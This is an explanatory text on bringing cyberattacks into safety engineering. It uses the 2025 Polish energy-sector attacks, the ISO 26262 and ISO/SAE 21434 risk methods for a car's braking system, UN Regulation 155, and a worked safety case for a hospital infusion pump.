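On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. A month later, Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which compares the attacks to arson because their aim was purely destructive.

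At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment in the unstaffed substations that connect each site to the grid. The grid operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

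In two cases the attackers disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and cut off the faulty section. This was a direct attack on a safety function, though losing the relays did not affect electricity generation. The relays still had their default login details. If the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations, the account the attackers used would have been switched off automatically.

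A safety engineer would recognise much of this as common-cause failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each site lost contact by chance on one day in 1,000. If the sites were independent, the chance that 30 particular sites would all lose contact on any given day would be 1 in 10 to the power of 90. But the sites had similar devices with known default passwords, and CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts at several facilities. Someone who has the password may therefore be able to attack all 30 sites almost as easily as one.

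At the large heating plant, the attackers had stolen information over a long period and obtained accounts with broad privileges. Someone had been exploring the network as early as March, with a particular interest in the industrial controls, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same group. The attackers later tried to erase the data on the plant's computers, but security software blocked them. The software therefore protected a small city's heat supply, whether or not anyone had listed it as a safety measure.

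CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, describes another December 2025 attack on the Polish energy sector that the January report did not mention. Attackers shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The operators responded quickly, the outage was short, and customers did not lose heat.

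The attackers had come in through a private mobile network, a service that phone companies sell to businesses so that their equipment can communicate without using the public internet. A configuration error allowed any device on the network to connect to any other. CERT Polska believes this is the first real attack to use such a route, and found that the same configuration is common among Polish organisations. An engineer could truthfully have said that the plant's controls were on a private network, and a reviewer might have accepted this as evidence of isolation without asking who else was on it.

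Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, but the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence. A safety case doesn't usually need to settle this, since the plant has to withstand the same actions whoever carries them out. The attackers' identity matters more to an owner who wants to argue that defending against them is the state's job.

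### The doubtful attack at Oldsmar

In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, a town of about 15,000 people. According to the sheriff, someone had taken remote control of a computer at the treatment plant and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the pointer move and restored the setting immediately. The sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and other checks would probably have caught the change first.

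The Oldsmar case quickly became a standard example of an attack on public safety. Two years later Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. This does not prove that an employee was responsible, but it means Oldsmar is not an established case of an attack.

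The sheriff's account was plausible, since the plant had remote access software and a setting of 11,100 looks like sabotage. But a few accidental keystrokes could also have produced that setting. The reactor technician's altered limit was ambiguous in the same way.

The plant's designers don't need to know whether an intruder or a clumsy employee was responsible. A controller that rejects any setting above a safe maximum protects the town from both, as long as the intruder can't also change the maximum.

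### How far the incident record can be trusted

One well-documented case can refute a claim that something is impossible. Triton, for example, disproves the claim that no outsider can reach a separate safety controller. But even ten cases can't show how often attackers will try, especially when researchers carried out several of them to show that it could be done. The Jeep hack was one of these demonstrations, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of attacks on cars.

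The absence of attacks is just as hard to interpret. When NHTSA closed its inquiry into the recalled cars, its *ODI Resume* (2016) listed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking. Three involved stalled engines and one sudden acceleration, but most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. The agency did not confirm hacking in any of them and found no crashes, injuries or deaths.

If the 1.4 million cars had spent an average of one year on the road before Sprint blocked the connection, the 3/N rule for events that nobody has observed would give at most two attacks per million cars a year. The rule assumes that someone would have noticed each attack and that the cars are independent trials, but an attacker with a working method could have attacked thousands of cars in a day. The absence of observed attacks is therefore better evidence that no such attacker acted during that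 year than that one is unlikely to act in the next.

Publicity can also increase the number of suspected attacks that owners report, even when actual attacks have not increased. NHTSA found that owners had submitted 26 of the 30 reports after the Wired article appeared. They were not necessarily careless, since a driver whose radio misbehaves can't rule out a hacker.

Many real incidents stay secret or come out late. The public learned about the smaller Polish heating plant more than seven months after the attack. In 2014 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that attackers had caused massive damage to a blast furnace at a steelworks, but did not name the works, so outsiders could not check the account. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment, legal liability and fear of encouraging other attackers. Some don't know they have been attacked, as happened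 after the first shutdown in the Triton case.

Confirmed physical harm to people has been rare. There appears to be no publicly confirmed death or injury from a remote attack on a car's driving functions, or from Maroochy, Stuxnet, Triton or the Polish attacks. The clearest exception involved trams in the Polish city of Łódź. In January 2008, according to police statements in the press, a 14-year-old boy who apparently treated the network as a toy switched the points with a modified television remote control. Four trams derailed and twelve people were injured.

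Deaths from indirect effects are harder to establish. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during a 2024 cyberattack on its blood-testing provider, and that a long wait for a test result was one of several contributing factors. The attackers wanted money and had not touched any medical device. An accident investigator would readily include the delay among the causes, but someone looking only for explosions and car crashes would miss it.

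Casualties may be low because few people want to cause this kind of harm, because it is technically difficult, or because other protections usually work. The cases contain some evidence for each explanation. Criminals mostly want money, the Triton attackers made a mistake that gave them away, and operators in Poland kept the heating running. An owner who wants to rely on the low number should find out which explanation applies to the plant, since an unstaffed substation, for example, has no operators on site to respond.

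## How ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 divide the work on cars

When Fiat Chrysler recalled its cars in 2015, the industry had an international standard for faults in a car's electronics but none for attacks on them. ISO 26262, the standard for faults, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and dates from 2011. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for attacks, appeared on 31 August 2021. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, wrote it with SAE, an association of vehicle engineers. SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021) limits the standard to electronics whose development or modification began after publication, so it doesn't cover cars like the recalled Jeeps.

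The scope statement of the current ISO 26262 does not mention attackers. Part 2 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) covers "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electronics, and engineers could argue about whether a forged brake command causes a malfunction. The brake unit that obeys the command is doing what its designers intended, although the car as a whole is not. In practice, they divide the work by cause. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, in *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, assign hardware faults, design errors and foreseeable non-malicious misuse to ISO 26262, and malicious misuse to ISO/SAE 21434. (Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with functions that work as designed but not well enough.)

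### From a malfunction to an integrity level

ISO 26262 rates malfunctions by hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers do this before they design the protections, so they ask what would happen if a function went wrong and nothing caught the error.

*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* analyses an automatic emergency braking system. Sensors measure the distance to the vehicle in front. A driver-assistance computer warns the driver when the gap is too small, and if the driver doesn't react, it signals the brake unit to slow the car.

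The analysis in Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) starts with a definition of the function and its boundaries. Engineers then list possible malfunctions and the driving situations in which each could hurt someone. For example, a car might brake hard with nothing ahead of it, which is dangerous on a busy motorway because the vehicle behind may not stop in time. Its brakes might also stay locked for a minute after it has stopped, which is usually just a nuisance but can kill people if the car is on a level crossing and a train is coming.

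Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each combination of malfunction and situation for severity, exposure and controllability. *SaSeVAL* (2021) uses the same three criteria from the standard to plan security tests. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive. Exposure is how often a car is in the situation, from E0, practically never, to E4, almost every drive. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people involved could avoid it.

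Assume that both braking events get S3 and C3. This is pessimistic, since people in a car on a crossing may have time to get out. The level then depends only on exposure:

| How often the situation occurs for a typical driver | Exposure | Level with S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than once a year | E1 | A |
| A few times a year | E2 | B |
| Once a month or more | E3 | C |
| On almost every drive | E4 | D |

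Busy motorways are E4, so braking without cause gets level D, the strictest. Standing on a level crossing as a train approaches is E1 at most, so the locked brakes get level A. The standard has a table for other combinations, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the brakes release when the driver wants to move off", for each hazardous event. The goal carries the level, called an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The level determines which design and test methods ISO 26262 recommends and how strongly. For level D, the standard also sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation, but it sets no such target for level A.

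HARA doesn't estimate how often a malfunction will occur. It assigns a level that determines how hard the engineers must work to make the malfunction rare. Attacks therefore undermine HARA less than they undermine the reactor's accident calculation, which multiplies failure frequencies. Locked brakes do the same damage whether a fault or an intruder locked them, so the severity rating applies unchanged to attacks.

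### A rare situation that an attacker can choose

The exposure rating does not carry over to attacks. Suppose that one stop in a million leaves a car on the rails with a train approaching. A fault that locks the brakes after a random stop has a one-in-a-million chance of holding the car there. An intruder who can read the car's position can wait for that stop, and one who can also apply the brakes can force the car to stop there. Level A is a reasonable rating for the fault, but not for an attack, because the intruder can choose when the brakes lock.

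An attacker can affect controllability too. The engineers may have judged that a driver could release locked brakes with a switch, but an intruder who can lock the brakes may also be able to disable the switch.

One possible remedy is to give the highest exposure rating to any situation an attacker could exploit. The locked brakes would then move from level A to level D, along with every other function whose misuse could kill people who can't avoid the harm. This would be expensive, and much of the extra work at level D is aimed at faults rather than attacks. Redundancy, for example, helps no more against a forged command than it did against the intruder at the reactor.

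It seems better to leave HARA unchanged and rate attacks separately, as the car industry does. But someone then has to compare the two analyses, because the people who build the brake-release function to ASIL A may not know that the security team considers it an attractive target.

### From an asset to a risk value

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate attacks using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020) work through a late draft of the method in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, using the standard's own example of a headlamp that dims automatically for oncoming traffic. The same steps can be applied to brakes.

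The analysts begin with assets, the things worth protecting. One asset is the messages that control the brake unit. The analysts want to protect the integrity of these messages, meaning that nobody has forged or altered them. They write a damage scenario, which describes the harm that could follow if integrity were lost. Here, the car cannot leave the level crossing and a train hits it. They also write a threat scenario, which describes how an attacker would cause that harm, in this case by forging the command that holds the brakes.

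An attack path lists the steps an attacker could take. For example, an attacker might break into the navigation unit over the mobile network, get past the gateway that separates it from the driving functions, and send the forged command to the brake unit.

The analysts rate the damage scenario's impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, so an S3 injury counts as severe and an S0 as negligible. For the headlamp, Dantas and colleagues rate the safety impact as major if the light goes out while driving at night, but only moderate if the driver can't switch it on, presumably because the driver notices before setting off.

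The shared severity scale gives the two teams a common measure of injury. But it was designed for a malfunction in one car, and its top grade is S3 however many people die. An attack that locks the brakes of a thousand cars at once therefore gets the same safety rating as an attack on one car, which seems a serious weakness.

### Rating how feasible an attack is

TARA has no exposure rating. It uses attack feasibility instead, which describes how easily someone could carry out the attack path. The standard allows several ways of rating it. The most detailed one considers five factors:

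- elapsed time, meaning how long it takes to find and exploit the weakness
- the attacker's expertise
- the knowledge of the system that the attack requires, and how hard it is to get
- the window of opportunity, meaning what kind of access the attacker needs and for how long
- the equipment that the attack requires

This is close to the proposal by Littlewood and colleagues to measure an attacker's effort instead of time between failures. An example in an annex to the standard gives points for each factor, with more points for a harder attack. The two columns below apply this scoring to the forged brake command, first for a team that has to discover the attack and then for someone who has obtained a working tool. The grades assigned to the two attackers are invented.

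| Factor | Team that discovers the attack | Person with a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 30 | 4 |
| Attack feasibility | Very low | High |

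On this scale, a score of 25 or more means very low feasibility, and 13 or less means high. The analysts combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk of 2 for the team that has to discover the attack and 5 for the person with the tool, although the car is the same in both columns. A feasibility rating can therefore go out of date overnight, whereas an exposure rating changes only as fast as people's driving habits.

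Dantas and colleagues write only that there "might be the need" for a threat model, but without one, a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) could report a risk of 2, and readers would have to guess that the value applies to the first attacker.

An analyst could use the window of opportunity to bring exposure back in. Because cars are seldom on level crossings, the analyst might rate the window "difficult", which is worth 10 points. The person with the tool would then score 14, and the feasibility would drop from high to medium. That would be a mistake if the attacker has permanent remote access and can wait until the car is on a crossing, because the factor concerns access to the car's systems, not the rarity of the dangerous situation.

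Analysts also have to decide how far inside the car to look. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a vehicle-level TARA assumes that attackers cannot directly reach internal parts. A function-level TARA can include routes that this assumption excludes, such as a connector on a circuit board through which technicians program a chip. It needs much more detail about the hardware and software, and analysts still do most of the work by hand, which is a problem if they have to repeat it after every software update. ISO/SAE (2021) aims to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods", and a three-year-old TARA will not account for newer ones.

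Once a company has a risk value, it decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe the standard's account of TARA as high-level principles, which leaves companies a lot of freedom. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, object that the standard sets no thresholds for action. Two companies could find the same risk in the same type of part, and one could fix it while the other accepts it. Costantino and colleagues also cite a study which found that the standard's three ways of rating feasibility are neither equivalent nor interchangeable.

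Companies have less discretion in a HARA. They can disagree about the ratings, but once they agree on S3, E4 and C3, the level is always D.

### The duty to communicate

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), which deals with cars that exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment, describes the addition as limited to the interface between functional safety and cybersecurity. One objective in Part 2 is a safety culture that "promotes effective communication with other disciplines". The edition also has an annex on how the two fields might interact, but companies don't have to follow it.

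People can easily read more into ISO 26262 than it requires, as a 2019 exchange on an engineering mailing list shows. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, had heard that security "must be considered" under the standard, and presumed that it had to be part of the hazard analysis. Ward (2019) replied in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* that the standard requires effective communication channels with related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. Engineers could set up such a channel without including any attacks in their hazard analysis.

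ISO/SAE 21434 likewise requires companies to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, such as functional safety, and to establish communication channels with them (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024, *TOMSAC*). Costantino and colleagues counted fifteen references to ISO 26262 in its text, compared with two to SAE J3061, the cybersecurity guidebook it replaced. ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 also have similar structures. A company that follows both produces a safety case and a cybersecurity case, each with its own plan, audit and assessment.

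By the earlier test for delegation, this is about half of what a safety case needs. Each side has a named party, and the two have to talk. But a company could conform by holding a monthly meeting, without agreeing on a specific claim, such as "nobody can forge a command that holds the brakes", or making the cybersecurity case part of the evidence for the safety case.

### When the two sets of requirements conflict

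Safety and security could conflict over how to protect the brake commands. The usual defence against forged messages is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with a secret key can calculate. An ordinary message on a car's CAN network carries at most eight bytes. If the code takes up three of them, a random guess has about one chance in 17 million of being right, but only five bytes are left for the command. A longer code would be harder to guess but leave less room. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues describe CAN as the first place where the trade-off between safety and security became apparent in cars.

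It is harder to decide what the brake unit should do when a message's code doesn't match. Ignoring the message stops a forged command, but it may also block a genuine emergency command from a computer that lost its key during a repair. A safety engineer worried about missed braking might want the unit to obey the message, while a security engineer would want the unit to reject it.

Neither standard settles such a conflict. According to Costantino and colleagues, an annex to ISO/SAE 21434 describes a strong cybersecurity culture as one that gives safety and cybersecurity the highest priority, which doesn't help a company that has to choose between them. The committees may have been wise not to rank the two. The right answer for the brakes depends on how often keys fail, how easily an attacker can reach the network, and whether the driver can still brake by hand, so a general rule would probably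 be wrong for some functions. But the standards could require the company to record the conflict, the decision and the person who made it.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues propose a method in which the development, safety and security teams meet at three points in the concept phase, to agree on responsibilities, then on goals, and then on detailed requirements and measures. The teams fill in tables that show where security goals support or conflict with safety goals. If they find a conflict, they look for alternative designs and compare them. For the brakes, the teams might let the unit accept an unverified command to slow down, but never one to stay locked.

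### Published criticism of the interface

The most common complaint is that the duty to communicate comes without a procedure. Skoglund and colleagues find "little guidance" on turning it into a practical process. They propose eight points at which the teams should align their work, four during design and four during testing. One is risk analysis, where the teams should align their assumptions about exposure and likelihood. This would catch the level crossing problem, because the safety team would have to explain that its E1 rating assumes a random moment. Skoglund and colleagues call the eight points the minimum for effective alignment, but admit that nobody has tested whether the points are sufficient.

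Thomas objected for a different reason. He wrote that if security had to be part of the safety work, developers and assessors would have to search for an approved way to do it, and he knew of no international standard that offered one. ISO/SAE 21434 has since filled much of that gap. He also warned that most off-the-shelf components could not be used in functions that need a high degree of assurance, because nobody can vouch for the whole supply chain. The standard does not remove that difficulty, but it requires carmakers and suppliers to agree on who does which security work.

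According to the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025), engineers developed safety and security measures separately, with little thought for how they would coexist, so the two fields ended up with largely incompatible assumptions and models. Exposure and attack feasibility are a good example. Both describe how readily harm could come about, but no formula converts an exposure rating of E1 into a feasibility rating.

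There is less evidence about what companies do. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of the European car industry by Huber and colleagues, in which most organisations did not actively consider how their safety and security requirements affect each other. That survey was exploratory and came three years before ISO/SAE 21434, so it is better evidence of why the industry needed the duty than of whether the duty works.

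### One analysis for faults and attacks

*Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, published in 2024, tries to avoid the interface problem by combining HARA and TARA. It examines the emergency braking system described above, on an experimental vehicle.

The analysts start from commands instead of malfunctions or assets. A command can be dangerous if the computer fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For example, brakes can stay locked because the computer continues the braking command for too long. For each dangerous command, the analysts draw a tree of the components that could be responsible. Under each component they list six kinds of attack, such as forging a message or blocking a service, and accidental failure as a seventh possibility. The lowest branches show the attacker's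 steps or how a fault spreads.

They then rate the causes on a single risk matrix and translate the results into an ASIL for the safety team and a security risk level for the security team. For attacks, the rating combines severity, feasibility and controllability. Including controllability improves on the usual TARA, because an attack is less dangerous if the driver can easily correct it.

The case study produced trees for the braking system, risk ratings for the causes in them, and a refined list of safety and security requirements. It concludes that the method effectively supports the concept phase of development. That is plausible, and putting a failed sensor and a forged reading in the same tree makes it hard for either team to overlook the other's concerns. But the method's own developers ran the demonstration, and it covered only one function of one vehicle, so it is weak evidence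 that two separate teams would have done worse.

The severity rule also looks risky. The analysts rate each scenario for safety, financial, operational and privacy losses and use the highest of the four ratings. A purely financial loss rated 3 therefore counts as much as a death, and it could raise the ASIL, which is supposed to concern only injury. A company using the method should keep the safety rating separate until it has assigned the ASIL.

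### What UN Regulation 155 makes compulsory

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but many countries legally require carmakers to deal with attacks. Countries that implement UN Regulation 155 make compliance with it a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. The regulation covers passenger cars, buses and trucks, among others. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it, so a car sold only there needs no such approval.

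The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which covers identifying risks, testing vehicles, handling suppliers and watching for new attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, take measures against them and test that the measures work. After the sale it must keep monitoring for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

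An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including forged messages. Costantino and colleagues consider it a weakness that ISO/SAE 21434 has no such list, since each carmaker could draw up its own and miss something. They also point out that the regulation, like the standard, states what a company must do but not how to do it. Companies mostly use ISO/SAE 21434 for the method.

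Regulation 155 gives the manufacturer sole responsibility for dealing with attacks on the whole vehicle and requires an outside authority to examine the evidence. These requirements are much firmer than the duty to communicate. They might have helped with the weaknesses that Checkoway and colleagues found where one supplier's code met another's, because the manufacturer can no longer treat a bought-in unit as someone else's responsibility. But the regulation does not require the manufacturer to include the security evidence in an ISO 26262 safety case, or to revisit a level A rating when the TARA finds a high risk.

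Regulators have tied safety and cybersecurity together more closely for at least one function. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, requires compliance with Regulation 155 and consideration of "cyber-attacks having an impact on the safety of the vehicle". A manufacturer therefore cannot get such a system approved by showing only that it is protected against faults.

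### The revisions of both standards

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards institute, lists October 2024 as the start of work on Part 2. It numbers the part as a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. ISO's *Road vehicles* entry for Part 8 lists 14 October 2026 as the start of a twelve-week vote, which would end in early January 2027. ISO lists the same start date for Part 10, which contains guidance.

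The scope statement in the entry for Part 8 still refers to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and does not mention attackers. Catalogues sometimes reuse the wording of the previous edition, so this is not conclusive, but there is no sign that the committee wants to bring attacks into HARA. DIN lists Part 3, which contains HARA, under the new title "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase", but this does not show whether the exposure rating will change.

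The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is much further off. In December 2025 John Krzeszewski, a co-convener of the joint working group, expected development to begin in 2026 and take more than three years, which means 2029 at the earliest. Krzeszewski (2025) reports in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that the group has decided to keep the scope and structure. It plans more guidance on carrying out a TARA in different circumstances, for example when a supplier doesn't know which car its part will go into. It also wants at least two worked examples, so that companies don't treat a single one as a blueprint. His list, which covers only the major themes, doesn't include conflicts with safety requirements.

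Krzeszewski attributes part of the delay to other joint projects, including one on cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). CALs are meant to set how rigorous the security work on a part has to be, roughly as ASILs do for safety. The 2021 standard describes them only in an optional annex. The same project, which was still under way in December 2025, also covers targeted attack feasibility, which is how difficult the designers intend an attack to be. Both would help a carmaker that buys its brake unit from a supplier. The carmaker can already order a unit developed to ASIL D and expect the supplier to know what that involves, but if it orders a "secure" one, the two companies still have to work out what "secure" means.

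## Building a safety argument that includes attackers

Anyone writing a safety case, like the buyer of a "secure" brake unit, has to spell out what should be proved. As an example, Bloomfield and colleagues outlined a safety case for a single device without considering attackers, then went through it claim by claim to see what attackers would change. The device could be a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate.

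### One device, argued twice

If the device is a hospital pump, the top claim in the original outline is that the pump delivers its service "OK", which might mean that it works, staff can operate it and it is safe. Supporting this claim requires arguing that the pump is OK when the hospital starts using it and that it will stay OK.

The argument about the start works backwards from the ward to the factory. The author claims that staff have had the right training, that a technician has configured the pump correctly, and that the pump was sound when the hospital bought it. Usually nobody has evaluated that particular pump, only another of the same model, so the author has to claim that the evaluated pump is safe and that the supply chain delivers an equivalent one. The argument about the future covers events such as failed components and changes in the surroundings. Here the author claims that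 the pump or another system will detect these events and respond to them.

Most of the outline survives when attackers come in, but some claims change and others are new:

| Part of the argument | Without attackers | With attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Often implicit | A stated threat model, including any outside protection the argument relies on |
| Future events | Failures and other benign changes | Malicious events as well |
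| Supply chain | The delivered pump matches the evaluated one | The same claim, but someone may have tampered with the pump |
| Confidentiality | No claim | The pump does not leak valuable information or information that helps an attacker |
| Other systems | No claim | The pump does not help anyone attack it or anything else |

The supply chain claim can be worded the same way, but it needs different evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues already call it tricky to support when the delivered pump has "small" software changes. An attacker might also replace the program with one that passes the hospital's delivery checks. Attackers can target the evidence too. Safety standards require engineers to justify their trust in the tools they use, but a malicious tool could insert code or leave a fault out of its report. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest matching each claim and its evidence to the organisation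 responsible, which would provide the named owner that a real delegation needs.

As with the reactor's recipe, stolen information about the pump matters to safety only if it helps someone plan an attack. For example, details of the maker's programming tools could help an attacker prepare a malicious update.

The claim about other systems is probably the biggest change. A pump can deliver the right dose while an intruder uses it to reach the hospital's other equipment. An author who considers only the pump's own patient would find nothing wrong. The Polish heating plant's private mobile network had this kind of problem because any device on it could connect to any other.

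Bloomfield and colleagues also used a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to find security measures that would support the claims. For the claim that the device is configured correctly, they picked ten, such as managing accounts and giving each person only the access they need. This is a convenient way to find gaps, but a hospital can have all ten measures on paper and still have a badly configured pump. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect it to be "problematical" to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which is unsurprising because the test involves weighing the cost of another measure against the risk it would remove.

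The example is only an outline, and nobody collected evidence for a real pump. It still shows that adding a "Security" chapter at the end would not be enough, because attackers also affect the claims about training, configuration and purchasing.

### Which attackers the system must withstand

No pump can withstand an attacker with unlimited money, time and access, so the author has to decide which attackers the pump must withstand. Bloomfield and colleagues call these attackers "design basis threats", as the NRC does.

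The NRC's design basis threat for sabotage, as revised in 2007, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die. They may come in several groups, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers is secret, but plant owners know it, and the NRC stages mock attacks to test the plants' guards.

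The NRC has set the limit at the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. This is a judgement about what the guards can do, so it does not imply that larger attacks are unlikely. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the NRC had set the limit, because the process gave the industry an opportunity to influence the threat assessment and the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably handle.

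In 2007 the NRC still did not require nuclear plants to defend against attack by aircraft, because it relied on the military and airport security to prevent it. But two years later it required the designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit one. This is a good way to treat an attacker whom someone else is responsible for stopping, because the designers still find out what happens if that protection fails.

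IEC 62443, the series on industrial control systems, has a ready-made scale of four security levels:

- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- Level 3 protects against sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation.
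- Level 4 protects against sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, the same specific skills and high motivation.

The owner divides the plant into zones and chooses a target security level for each. At the chemical reactor, the shutdown controllers might need level 3 and the office printers level 1. The owner then compares each target with the level the equipment can support and the level the finished installation achieves. Security levels are numbered like safety integrity levels but are not tied to failure rates, so a controller can have level 3 on both scales for unrelated reasons.

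Real attackers do not always fit the scale. Vitek Boden, the former contractor at Maroochy, had a laptop and a radio, which suggests level 2. But he knew the pumping stations as well as anyone in level 3, and he was persistent enough for level 4. The four definitions also leave out the attacker's existing access, although a working password can replace much skill. A safety case that cites a security level should therefore also describe the attacker's access. TARA, which is used for cars, comes closer to covering access because analysts rate the window of opportunity for each attack path.

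Any such line is a scope exclusion, though a narrower one than leaving out all attackers. The claim "The shutdown withstands attackers up to level 3" excludes everyone in level 4. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) lists several ways to define a complete security assessment, and most of them contain such an exclusion. For instance, an assessment can be complete for known attacks, or for an intruder who can insert, replay or block messages. The second definition would miss someone who learns a secret key by measuring how much power a chip uses.

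So the author has to justify where the line is drawn. Saying that Level 4 would cost too much, even if true, does not make the people near the reactor any safer. A better justification is that a named authority deals with stronger attackers, or that the harm stays limited even if they succeed. The reactor's relief valve supports the second justification, because it works the same way however much the intruder spent on altering the controllers. The owner of a petrochemical plant can't simply argue that no state would attack it, since US prosecutors have linked the Triton attackers, who chose such a target, to a Russian state institute. Bloomfield and colleagues add that owners should plan how to recover, because design basis threats are hard to determine and the line may be in the wrong place.

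### A single merged case

The revised outline for the pump is a merged case, with safety and security claims in one argument. The main advantages are that one code review can support both kinds of claim, and that conflicts between them are easier to notice under the same top claim. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) can now help medical device makers with such arguments. It contains requirements and guidance for assurance cases (structured arguments like safety cases, but for any property) that manufacturers and hospitals can use to tell each other about risks. This exchange matters for the pump because its maker doesn't control the hospital's network.

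Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević describe several drawbacks of merging safety and security analyses in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*. Joint methods tend to be more complex and may take longer than two separate analyses. They also require companies to change more of their existing practice. It isn't clear that a joint analysis finds hazards and weaknesses as well as separate specialists would. Johnson and Kelly discuss workshops in which safety and security specialists go through a system together, prompted by a list of words such as "late" or "forged". They note that these workshops are slow to organise and work only if everyone taking part is competent.

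A merged document still needs a restricted annex for details such as the password test results. If the argument has no clear internal boundaries, each security patch may require a new review of the whole argument.

### Two cases with agreed exchange points

Johnson and Kelly's alternative, in which separate teams meet at agreed points, depends on a shared structure. They took five principles from software safety and reworded them for security. Engineers must define requirements, preserve their intent when breaking them into smaller ones, and satisfy them. Engineers must also deal with weaknesses that the software introduces, and they need more confidence when the software contributes more to risk.

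Because the two arguments have the same form, software can link their parts. At the reactor, the security team's record "night shift shares a password" might be linked to the safety team's hazard "someone alters the shutdown program". When the security team changes its record, the hazard's record changes too. This would have prevented the earlier problem, where the report on the shared password went only to the head of IT. But the software can follow only the links that somebody has made, so it misses any connection that neither team has thought of.

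Nigam and colleagues propose passing a number across such a link. They express confidence in a safety argument as three values that add up to 1. In their example, belief is 0.70, disbelief is 0.20 and uncertainty is 0.10, and the security assessment has a weight of 2. If nobody has assessed security, belief falls to 0.23 and uncertainty rises to 0.70. An assessment that finds an unacceptable risk raises disbelief to about 0.73, and one that finds an acceptable risk raises belief to 0.90.

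The formula's treatment of a missing security assessment is sensible because it gives the safety team a reason to ask for one. The reward for a good assessment is harder to defend, because disbelief falls from 0.20 to 0.07 even if all the original disbelief came from a badly tested valve that the security team never looked at. Nigam and colleagues present the formula as a simple example and say that others are possible. A better formula would let a good security assessment remove only the doubts about security.

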